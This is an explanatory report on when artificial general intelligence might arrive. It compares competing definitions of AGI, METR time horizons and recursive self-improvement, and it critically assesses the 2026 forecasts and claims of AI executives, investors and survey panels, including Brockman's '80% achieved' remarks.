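# When will AGI arrive? Forecasts by AI executives, researchers and forecasters, and how well they hold up

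## What exactly is being forecast when someone forecasts AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The word "general" distinguishes it from programs that do one thing well, such as chess engines. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, coined the term in a 1997 conference paper that few people noticed. A few years later Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with the same term while helping the researcher Ben Goertzel find a title for a book, and it caught on. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that DeepMind made AGI a company goal in 2010 and OpenAI did the same in 2015.

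The people who run AI companies now put dates on AGI, and some say it is already here, but they mean very different things by it. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said, "I think we've achieved AGI," and pointed out that Fridman "didn't say forever". Later in the same conversation he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. The two claims are consistent because the billion-dollar company is a much narrower test than most researchers have in mind.

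### What a forecast needs

A forecast that people can check names an event, a date and a probability. Nobody can score a statement like "AGI in a few years", because it sets no deadline and lets whoever made it decide afterwards what AGI meant. Careful forecasters give probabilities for several dates, such as 10% by one year and 50% by a later one, which also shows how unsure they are. The year at 50% is the median forecast, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. For a group, the median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted.

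The median year in an AGI forecast is easy to misread when it assumes that AGI will arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the spring 2026 results of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does come by then, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the chance by 2050 is about 40% (80% × 50%), and it reaches 50% some years later.

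Someone who gives a 60% probability to an event that doesn't happen may still be a good forecaster, but only their record over many questions can show it. Each question needs resolution criteria, which are conditions fixed in advance that decide whether the forecast came true. These are easy to write for an election, but they are most of the difficulty in a question about AGI. LEAP avoids this difficulty by using its panelists' opinions as the criterion, so its AGI question resolves as true when more than half of them agree that AGI exists.

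Small changes in a question's wording can shift the forecast by decades. In late 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047, but that they could take over every occupation only by 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large. They also varied the form of the question. Researchers asked to name a year for each probability gave a 50% chance of reaching the "every task" milestone within 17 years, compared with 34 years for those asked to name a probability for each year.

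### The main definitions

Six definitions cover most forecasts and claims about AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". LEAP's definition is stricter and more detailed. The researcher surveys use "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The fourth definition comes from *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that has drawn about 1,800 forecasters. It has four conditions, which a copy with the same title on Manifold, another prediction site, gives in full. The last two definitions come from researchers at Google DeepMind. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a ladder of levels, and *Measuring Progress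 Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for testing mental abilities.

| Definition | Human yardstick | How much the AI must do | Physical work | Cost | How anyone would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans", no level given | Most economically valuable work | Unclear | No limit | No stated procedure |
| LEAP, Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance | 90% of useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation | Left out | At most five times human labor | Majority of the panel agrees |
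| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Human workers | Every task | Included | Below human cost | No stated procedure |
| Metaculus, copy on Manifold | Fixed pass marks | Four tests | Assembling a model car | No limit | Demonstration, developers' statement or committee vote |
| "Competent AGI", Morris and colleagues | Median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks | Not required | No limit | A standard benchmark, still to come |
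| Cognitive framework, Burnell and colleagues | Representative adults with a secondary education | Ten mental faculties | Motor control is on the list | No limit | No single pass mark |

OpenAI's wording has the advantage of referring to something economists measure. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and that an AI has to be deployed before anyone can measure the economic value of its work. A system could be able to do a job for years before law or custom allows it to. Commercial agreements have also produced odd definitions. Kahn cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft, its main investor, defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A fixed term has since replaced that provision, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a commentary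 on a Chinese business site.

The Metaculus conditions look much more solid. A single system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who are trying to expose the machine exchange text, images and audio with it;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari Formula One car from human-readable instructions, given suitable robotic hardware;
- average at least 90% on a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge;
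- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

The system has to be "unified", not four specialist programs joined together, so it must be able to, for instance, explain its exam answers or report on its progress with the car. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, argues that this bar is both too high and too low. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system might do most office work and still fail on the car. Or a system might pass all four tests and be useless for most remote jobs, because none of the tests involves long projects or new scientific ideas. The conditions have also changed. Manifold's copy requires at least 75% in every subject of the knowledge exam, while a March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* requires only the 90% average.

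Morris and colleagues replace a single AGI threshold with a set of levels. They separate generality, the range of things a system can do, from performance, how well it does them. A pocket calculator, for example, performs superbly but has no generality. Performance starts at Level 1, "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person), followed by "Competent" and "Expert", the 50th and 90th percentiles of adults who have the skill in question. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the top two levels as the 99th percentile and better than everyone. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT "Emerging". They think most older definitions of AGI correspond to "Competent", and OpenAI's to the 99th-percentile level, which they now call "Exceptional". LEAP's standard lies between those two. Two people forecasting "AGI" in good faith can therefore mean systems a couple of levels apart.

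The 2026 framework adds a way to measure progress, which the ladder lacked. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. An AI and a large sample of adults would take the same unpublished tests under the same conditions, and the results would show what share of people the AI beats on each faculty. Kahn reports that a system would need to reach at least the human median on all ten to count as AGI. Burnell and colleagues are more cautious, writing that a system above all ten medians is "likely to perform well in many real-world contexts", and that even one at the 99th percentile on every faculty would call for further scrutiny. They also concede that good tests are largely missing for metacognition, attention,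 learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public Google contest to build some.

### The time horizon

Many forecasts rely on a narrower measure that already exists, the time horizon. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, times skilled professionals on a set of mostly software tasks, then gives AI models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the professionals take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. It is not how long the AI can work alone; as METR (2026) explains, the AI usually finishes much sooner than a person would. The estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. The estimates also apply only to the kind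 of work tested. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, and one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the tasks are self-contained, so a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire, not for someone who already knows the project.

### One model against the definitions

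OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Huang announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a threshold, and compares the model's published results with tests researchers have proposed.

Astra easily qualifies as AGI under the loosest definition, as did its predecessors. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford wrote in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI because they could do an open-ended range of things that nobody had trained them to do. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes Agüera y Arcas still defending the view: "We got AGI when we started to have language." Morris and colleagues reply that range is not enough if the system is unreliable at much of what it attempts.

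HLMI is at the other end of the range, and Astra is far from meeting it. "Every task" includes physical ones. The researchers' survey also covered wiring a house and the work of a surgeon, and Astra's results provide no evidence about either. Strictly speaking, HLMI is not a standard for any single model, since different machines could do different tasks.

Astra also falls short of the Metaculus conditions, mainly because of the car. A model that scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, should have little trouble with a knowledge exam or interview-level coding. But the headline results on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, cover computer use, browsing, software, cybersecurity, science and professional work, and do not include robotics. For Turing's imitation game, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The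 "unified" rule also matters for a proof that OpenAI published within days of the launch, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, which the AGI Society relays, a stronger internal model produced the proof and Astra formalized and verified it, so the proof counts for OpenAI's research as a whole and not for Astra.

LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, so Astra comes closer to meeting it, but breadth and reliability are still problems. The AI has to outperform a top-tenth professional in every desk occupation. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer software, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. These scores don't compare Astra with professionals, but they make it hard to believe that it would beat them in every occupation. Huxiu gives Astra's time horizon as 12 hours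 at 50% success and only 70 minutes at 80%. (Huxiu describes these as hours of independent work, a misreading METR warns against.) An employer who needs 80% reliability can therefore delegate far less than the 12-hour figure suggests, and METR points out that some tasks are not worth automating below 98%. The definition's cost limit is harder to check. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one run of a single benchmark cost $26,000, but that figure means little without a comparison to human pay for the same work. Astra probably fails LEAP's definition on the evidence so far, though the formal decision would be up to the panel.

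With OpenAI's own definition, the answer depends on how the reader interprets it, and the charter offers no way to choose between interpretations. "Most" work could mean most tasks, most hours or most wages, and it is unclear whether physical work such as plumbing counts. If "highly autonomous" means that a manager can leave the system alone for a day and trust the result, an 80% success rate on 70-minute tasks is evidence that the system falls short. If it means that the system can do most separate office tasks when someone sets them up properly, Brockman has a case.

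DeepMind's two schemes leave the matter open because they lack tests. The most relevant evidence is on learning. ARC-AGI-3, run by the nonprofit ARC Prize, places an AI in small, unfamiliar game worlds without instructions. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% in a setup that also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves. Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system with its built-in tools, which would support the higher figure, but they acknowledge that a person does not become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Huxiu adds that Astra invents useful shorthand for each game but discards it afterwards, so it does not build on what it learned in earlier tasks. Burnell and colleagues include that kind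 of lasting learning on their list. ARC Prize cautions that a near-perfect score on its benchmark is not proof of AGI.

### Recursive self-improvement

Some of the boldest forecasts are about recursive self-improvement (RSI) rather than AGI. RSI means that AI systems design and train their own successors, each of which can do the same. News reports often use the term for any AI that does AI research, without distinguishing between AI that helps researchers, AI that replaces them, and RSI itself.

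When AI helps researchers but people still run the project, the relevant measure is uplift, meaning how many times faster or more productive workers are with AI than without it. METR warns that uplift can't be calculated from a time horizon alone, because it also depends on how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing parts by hand. An AI that needs half as many interventions may not save half the labor, because the failures that remain tend to be more complicated. Uplift also differs from the pace of progress, which is how fast AI capabilities improve compared with an earlier period. Engineers who write code twice as fast will not make AI improve twice as fast if their experiments are waiting for computer chips.

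Replacement means that machines do the job instead of people. Grace and colleagues included "AI researcher" among the occupations in their survey and applied the same test as for truck drivers, which is whether machines can do the work unaided, better and more cheaply than people. Even full replacement does not necessarily speed up research. A company could swap its researchers for software that works at the same rate, and the main change would be to its wage bill.

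A feedback loop accelerates only if each generation of AI shortens the wait for the next. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about a version of this idea, an argument about an "intelligence explosion". The argument is that if AI does nearly all research and development, better AI speeds up further progress in AI, and within five years overall technological progress could be more than ten times faster. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which many years' worth of progress at the current rate happens in months.

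A forecast that AI will build its own successor by some date can come true without an intelligence explosion afterwards. Suppose a new generation takes 12 months to build, and each one halves the time needed for the next. The waits are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the total never exceeds 24 months, however many generations follow. Now suppose each generation works twice as fast as the last but faces a problem twice as hard. AI is still building its own successors, but every wait is 12 months and progress never speeds up.

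## When do AI company leaders and industry analysts say AGI will arrive?

During 2026, the heads of the large AI companies put AGI anywhere from "already here" to the mid-2030s. By the autumn, most of their dates fell before the end of 2029. The forecasts still unresolved in December 2026 are hard to compare because almost every speaker defines AGI differently or not at all, and several changed their position during the year.

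### Jensen Huang

Huang ran Nvidia until November 2026, when the company announced that he had resigned. He commented on AGI at least four times that year and meant something slightly different each time.

The "achieved" headlines come from the March interview. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* shows how modest the claim was. Fridman meant his billion-dollar test to describe an AI that could do Huang's own job, and suggested it might be five to 20 years away. Huang answered only the part about the billion dollars. He imagined an agent building a simple web app that a few billion people pay 50 cents each to use before the business folds. He argued that most websites of the early internet boom were no more sophisticated than what an agent can produce today. When asked whether an AI could run such a company, he said it was "possible" but named no case where one had. His claim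 can't be disproved because he set no deadline, although a single real example would confirm it.

On August 26 Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, asked Huang how AGI and recursive self-improvement would affect demand for chips. According to NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Huang replied that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI", and that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point". He cared more that AI was doing useful work at a profit, and that more computing power would bring more profit. He also called today's agents "kind of recursive" because they update a file of instructions after each run and do better the next time, though this is far short of designing and training a successor.

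Eleven days later, Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived, in response to the news that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia's chips (Duprey, 2026, *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”*). The only obvious change since August was Astra's release, and Huang named no test that it had passed. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026) notes that he also mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia processors behind the model and the 400,000 due to come online soon.

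Huang came closest to defining AGI later in September, at the All-In Summit, a technology conference. 龙 (2026), in *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠”*, reports that he again agreed the AGI moment had come, and said he judges AI one field at a time. He said a self-driving car doesn't need to make him an omelette, and he considers it superintelligent at driving because it has a tenth as many accidents as people do. This standard drops the "general" from artificial general intelligence, and chess programs met it decades ago. At the same event, Huang dismissed the predictions of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as unscientific.

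### Demis Hassabis

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, changed his view more than anyone else in 2026. In January, he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, but in October he told the Wall Street Journal, "It's soon."

| When he said it | What he said | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Probably three to five years | 2028–2030 |
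| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| April 2026 | A very good chance within five years | By 2031 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take a year at most | 2029–2031, or a year either side |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

The first row comes from 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, the second from Kahn's *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026), and the other three from 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). The June figure is from a conversation at Stanford's business school, which McDowell (2026) wrote up for the school.

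Hassabis's October forecast is two to seven years earlier than his January 2026 one, but it barely differs from his early 2025 forecast, since the October range lies entirely inside the earlier one. The January forecast looks like the exception, more cautious than those before and after it. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, warns that news outlets quote different earlier figures, so exactly how his forecast changed is disputed. The January forecast is also ambiguous, because Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AGI "within the decade", in Kahn's paraphrase, which could mean by 2030 or within ten years.

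In January, he explained his forecast by saying that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs", and he listed what was missing: learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. The same month, he told Kantrowitz in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy* that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". Progress on that list would be the natural reason to shorten the forecast.

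In its coverage of the October interview, 澎湃新闻, a Chinese news site, attributes the change in Hassabis's timeline partly to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company he also runs. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May and planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of the year. In February it reported that its software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, at predicting how drug molecules bind to proteins in the hardest cases. That result is impressive, but the software is a specialist tool, and its accuracy doesn't show that any AI can learn continuously or remember last month's work. In *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, Hunt (2026) treats the technical reason for the change as an open question, which seems right.

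Hassabis has kept his standard for AGI as high as before while shortening his forecast. At Davos he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, including the "highest levels of human creativity" found in great scientists and artists. In October he still referred to the full range of human abilities. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

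The test has a clear pass mark, which is rare in this field. It also demands far more than most definitions of AGI do, since almost no human would pass it. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the written record up to 1911 is tiny compared with what current models learn from, and a system might fail because it had too little training data.

### Dario Amodei

Amodei has kept to roughly the same date. Kanchwala recounts that at Davos in January 2025, Amodei said AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" in two to three years, which means between January 2027 and January 2028. 80,000 Hours quotes him from the same period as expecting a "country of geniuses in a data centre" on that schedule.

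A year later, again at Davos, he broke the forecast into parts. Kahn reports three predictions:

- AI models would replace the work of all software developers within a year;
- they would reach "Nobel-level" scientific research in several fields within two years;
- half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years.

The second part expires in January 2028, as does the 2025 forecast, so Amodei has not moved his deadline. That will make him easier to hold to account than people who push theirs back as time passes.

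The software prediction has to come true by late January 2027. As Kahn words it, the claim is very strong, because "all" includes the difficult jobs. Astra's time horizon of 70 minutes at 80% success in September suggests that the prediction, taken literally, will fail. A weaker reading, that AI does most of the coding while people decide what to build and check the results, is much more plausible.

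The number of jobs would not show which reading came true. In the March interview, Huang predicted that Nvidia would employ more software engineers because the purpose of their job is to solve problems, and writing code is a task within it. He argued that after AI became better than people at reading scans, hospitals hired more radiologists because they could treat more patients. If that pattern holds for software, Amodei could be right about the work even if the number of developers goes up.

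### Sam Altman

Altman, the head of OpenAI, has at different times put AGI in the future, the present and the recent past. TechSpot cites an earlier prediction of his that it would arrive by 2030. In January 2025 he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI" in the traditional sense of the term. According to Kahn, the company was also turning to superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than all humans combined. Kahn reported from Davos in January 2026 that Altman had said the world was already starting to slip past AGI.

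In late August 2026, *Jensen Huang szerint már itt van az AGI*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reported that by the end of that year OpenAI expected to have an internal system that Altman would call AGI. Reitzes mentioned the same target when he questioned Huang.

These statements are consistent only if Altman means different things by AGI on different occasions. He has partly admitted this, calling AGI "a very sloppy term" in an interview with Bloomberg around the time of the 2025 blog post. 80,000 Hours connects the confidence of early 2025 to o1 and o3, OpenAI's first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models impressed people inside the AI companies as well as the public, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all forecast at about that time that AGI would arrive soon.

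The end-of-2026 target has a firm deadline, but the only test of whether OpenAI has met it is Altman's opinion of a system that outsiders may never see. OpenAI could announce success without releasing anything. Brockman had already declared AGI reached with Astra in September, so this would not be the company's first such claim.

### Musk, Suleyman and Zuckerberg

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, shares the shortest timeline with Altman. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) lists him as expecting AGI by the end of 2026 and superintelligence by 2027. The site's companion piece, *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), reports that in October 2025 he gave Grok 5 a 10% chance of achieving AGI. The site is anonymous and openly hostile to such predictions, so its paraphrases deserve some caution.

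If the site reports his forecasts accurately, the October version was the better one. In it he gave a particular model a 10% chance of reaching AGI, which meant that the model would probably fall short. The later version gives a date but no probability, and neither version defines AGI. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because another system could reach AGI first, but someone who gives his own next model a 10% chance has little basis for being sure that AGI will arrive by the end of the following year.

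Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who was then head of Microsoft AI, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, which means by August 2027 at the latest. Like Amodei's claim, this one is about tasks, and "most" makes it much weaker than "all". It is still hard to check without a list of the tasks and an agreed standard for "fully".

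Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in a public letter in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight", without giving a year. Meta's spending is a better guide to how seriously he takes the idea. Kahn describes tens of billions of dollars going into enormous data centers. But a company can invest that much without being confident of a date, since AI well short of superintelligence could still earn the money back.

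### The investors

Two widely read predictions come from technology investors. In *2026*, an essay published in January, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital wrote, "AGI is here, now." The firm defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out", which it said requires knowledge, reasoning, and the ability to keep trying until the AI finds an answer. According to the essay, the last of these had arrived only in the previous few weeks, with coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

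In the essay's main example, a company founder asks an agent to find a candidate for a job promoting a technical product to software engineers. The agent searches job titles, finds them uninformative, switches to conference talks, checks which speakers have a following online, and looks for signs that any of them might be ready to leave their job. After 31 minutes it has one candidate and a draft email. The example illustrates persistence well and is a fair reply to anyone who thinks chatbots only answer questions. But the essay doesn't report how often agents succeed at such tasks, and it acknowledges that agents "hallucinate, lose context, and sometimes charge confidently down exactly the wrong path".

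Sequoia's own projection also fits poorly with its headline. The essay estimates that agents could work reliably for about 30 minutes in January 2026. Extending METR's trend, in which time horizons double about every seven months, it projects that agents will handle a full day of expert work by 2028 and a full year's worth by 2034. (Going from 30 minutes to eight hours takes four doublings, or 28 months, so the 2028 date follows from the assumptions.) Most managers would not consider an employee generally capable if they could trust that person for only half an hour at a time. Sequoia writes, "We are investors," and disclaims any authority to offer a technical definition.

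One of the nine forecasts in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The report is an annual survey of the field led by Nathan Benaich, a venture investor. An article on the 2025 edition, *The Year AI Went Industrial*, notes that he acknowledges conflicts of interest without specifying them.

The State of AI Report (2026) promises that each of its predictions will have a named event, a threshold and a deadline, so that the next edition can grade it as a hit, a partial hit or a miss. "AGI 2027" breaks that rule because it gives only a year. Another forecast on the same list could be tested by experiment. The forecast is that an autonomous team of AIs, choosing its own research agenda, will beat human-led research on AI models when both have equal time and computing power. The result would reveal more about recursive self-improvement than an argument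 over whether AGI had arrived.

Benaich's team deserves credit for grading its own predictions in public, which few forecasters in the industry do. Of its ten predictions from 2025, it counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. One correct prediction was that a Chinese lab would overtake the American labs on a major leaderboard. The Chinese model Kimi K3 did this in July on a ranking for web development. One wrong prediction was that a video game generated by AI in real time would become the year's most-watched title on the streaming site Twitch.

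The team graded its partial hits generously. For example, it predicted that President Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. Trump did issue an order against state AI laws, but it worked through lawsuits and funding pressure, and the team found no such Supreme Court ruling. It still counted the prediction as a partial hit. In its report, the team advises readers to treat partial hits "with appropriate suspicion".

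Of the 69 predictions graded since 2018, the team counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. That is 48% fully right, or 57% with half credit for partials. Many of the predictions were about unlikely events, so being right half the time could reflect real skill, but it could also reflect a good choice of questions. The predictions have no probabilities attached, so nobody can tell which, or turn the record into odds for AGI in 2027. The team's finding that its misses had more to do with timing than direction is more useful here, because "AGI 2027" is a prediction about timing.

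### The claims side by side

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Definition of AGI | Could anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | March 2026 | Achieved | AI that builds a $1 billion company, even briefly | Only if it comes true |
| Huang | August 2026 | Achieved "for many tasks" | None | No |
| Huang | September 2026 | Arrived | None in the post; later, field by field | No |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Two to three years | All human cognitive abilities | Partly; he has proposed a test |
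| Amodei | January 2025 | Two to three years | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | Partly |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Work of all software developers within a year | Not an AGI claim | Yes, if "all" means all |
| Altman, OpenAI | August 2026 | Internal system by end of 2026 | Altman's own judgment | Not by outsiders |
| Musk | By March 2026 | End of 2026 | None | Date only |
| Suleyman | February 2026 | Most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months | Not an AGI claim | Partly |
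| Zuckerberg | July 2025 | Superintelligence "in sight" | None | No |
| Sequoia Capital | January 2026 | Here now | "The ability to figure things out" | No |
| State of AI Report | Autumn 2026 | "AGI 2027" | None | Date only |

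## What does it mean to say that AGI is 80% achieved?

In 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described progress toward AGI as a percentage instead of giving a date. Around the start of April he said AGI was 70 to 80% achieved, in May he said 80%, and in September he said OpenAI had achieved it. He never explained what the percentage measured, and depending on the answer, the remaining wait in spring 2026 could have been anything from zero to several years.

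### What Brockman said

The claim began with a podcast interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, in which Kantrowitz asked Brockman whether he agreed with Huang that AGI was already here. Brockman answered that people could debate it, and that where to draw the line was "more of a vibe" than science. Kantrowitz took this as a no, and Brockman replied, "I'd say I'm basically like 70-80% there." Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI*, reported the remark on April 2 and dated it to that week.

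His reason in April was that AI is "jagged", meaning that it writes code at a superhuman level but still struggles with some very basic tasks. By his personal definition, AGI arrives when AI can do almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer, even if it remains much better at some than at others. He thought it "extremely clear" that this would happen within the next couple of years.

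A month later he gave a different reason, this time under oath in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders. Lopatto and Lawler, who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported that he put AGI at 80% when OpenAI's own lawyers questioned him. Earlier that day, Musk's lawyer had pressed him about his stake of almost $30 billion in the company, an exchange that Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) dates to May 4. The Verge paraphrases the number but quotes his explanation: the models are "smart and capable but they're not fully connected to the world", and society is still working out how to integrate them.

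Brockman explained what he meant by connection in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded shortly before GPT-6 Astra's launch. According to 卜, in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”*, he said that for two years engineers had needed to write a connector for each program they wanted an AI to use, and that many programs offer nothing to connect to. An AI that can operate a screen as a person does avoids this problem, and Brockman called that ability close to a "universal connector". He also said that most people's threshold for AGI would be met by OpenAI's previous model, Astra or the next one.

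The move from 80% in May to "achieved" in September has a coherent explanation, which is that connection was missing and Astra's ability to use a computer supplied it. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Brockman pointed to computer use at the launch as a possible start of the AGI era, and said AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the single moment he once expected.

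The story covers only part of what Brockman had said was missing. Astra's score on OSWorld 2.0, the computer-use test, suggests that the connector is not yet universal. Brockman also told Stratechery that companies still need guardrails, oversight and ways to trace what the AI does, which is the integration problem he had described in court. Computer use also doesn't settle April's complaint about basic tasks. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree* that he would eat his hat if Astra didn't fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do.

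Brockman's September claim was also more qualified than the headlines suggested. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. At the same briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Shortly before, Altman had said that AGI was "close, at least" and also an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

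钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reports that a second OpenAI executive, chief research officer Mark Chen, also estimated in late August that the company had covered 80% of the distance. He and Brockman probably had different things in mind, or neither had a scale at all, because on a single scale OpenAI would have made no progress between early May and late August and then finished the last fifth within two weeks. 钛媒体 objects that nobody outside OpenAI can check what the 80% is a percentage of. As a fair test, it proposes that by the end of 2026 OpenAI should be able to show an internal system that clearly beats people on a broad, independently chosen sample of economically valuable tasks.

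### Four ways to read the number

"80% achieved" can mean that AI can do 80% of tasks. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the models released around December 2025 went from doing about 20% of "your tasks" to about 80%. The last 20 points could take longer than those 60 did, because the remaining tasks are the ones the models find hardest. If each year's models could do half of the tasks that the previous year's could not, the share would rise from 80% to 90% in one year, but would take more than four years to get from 80% to 99%.

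OpenAI could have published better evidence for this reading, but one of its own benchmarks of economic work was absent from the launch, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Another 80% figure from the same spring covers only one kind of work at one company, so it isn't evidence for this reading. It comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code*, and could mean that AI writes 80% of the lines or only that it has some part in producing them.

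Brockman's words fit best if the 80% is a share of the engineering. He told Kantrowitz that "with maybe a little bit more, we will absolutely be there". He said of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that the company had done "the super hard part", building a capable AI, and that making it broadly useful was much easier. If he is right, the last 20% should take well under a fifth of the total time.

An old programmers' joke, usually credited to Tom Cargill of Bell Labs, suggests the opposite, that the last 10% of the code takes as long as the first 90%. The reading also assumes that OpenAI knows what remains to be built. Hassabis said in January that continual learning was still unsolved, and nobody can say what fraction of a project is finished if part of it depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

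The percentage could mean the share of the time needed to reach AGI that has already passed. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so by April 2026 it had pursued AGI for a little over ten years. If that was 70 to 80% of the time needed, AGI would take about another two and a half to four and a half years, arriving between late 2028 and autumn 2030. The answer depends heavily on the starting date. Counting from 2010, when DeepMind adopted the same goal, gives a wait of roughly four to seven years.

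"I'm basically like 70-80% there" could also be a probability, meaning that Brockman was 70 to 80% persuaded that AGI had arrived. On that reading there is probably no wait, and we can't infer from the number how long the wait would be if he were wrong. A listener might instead hear an 80% chance of AGI within his "couple of years". If the chance were the same every month, AGI would be as likely as not to arrive within about ten months. His next sentence, "So I think we're quite close," makes both readings less likely, because "close" describes how far away AGI is.

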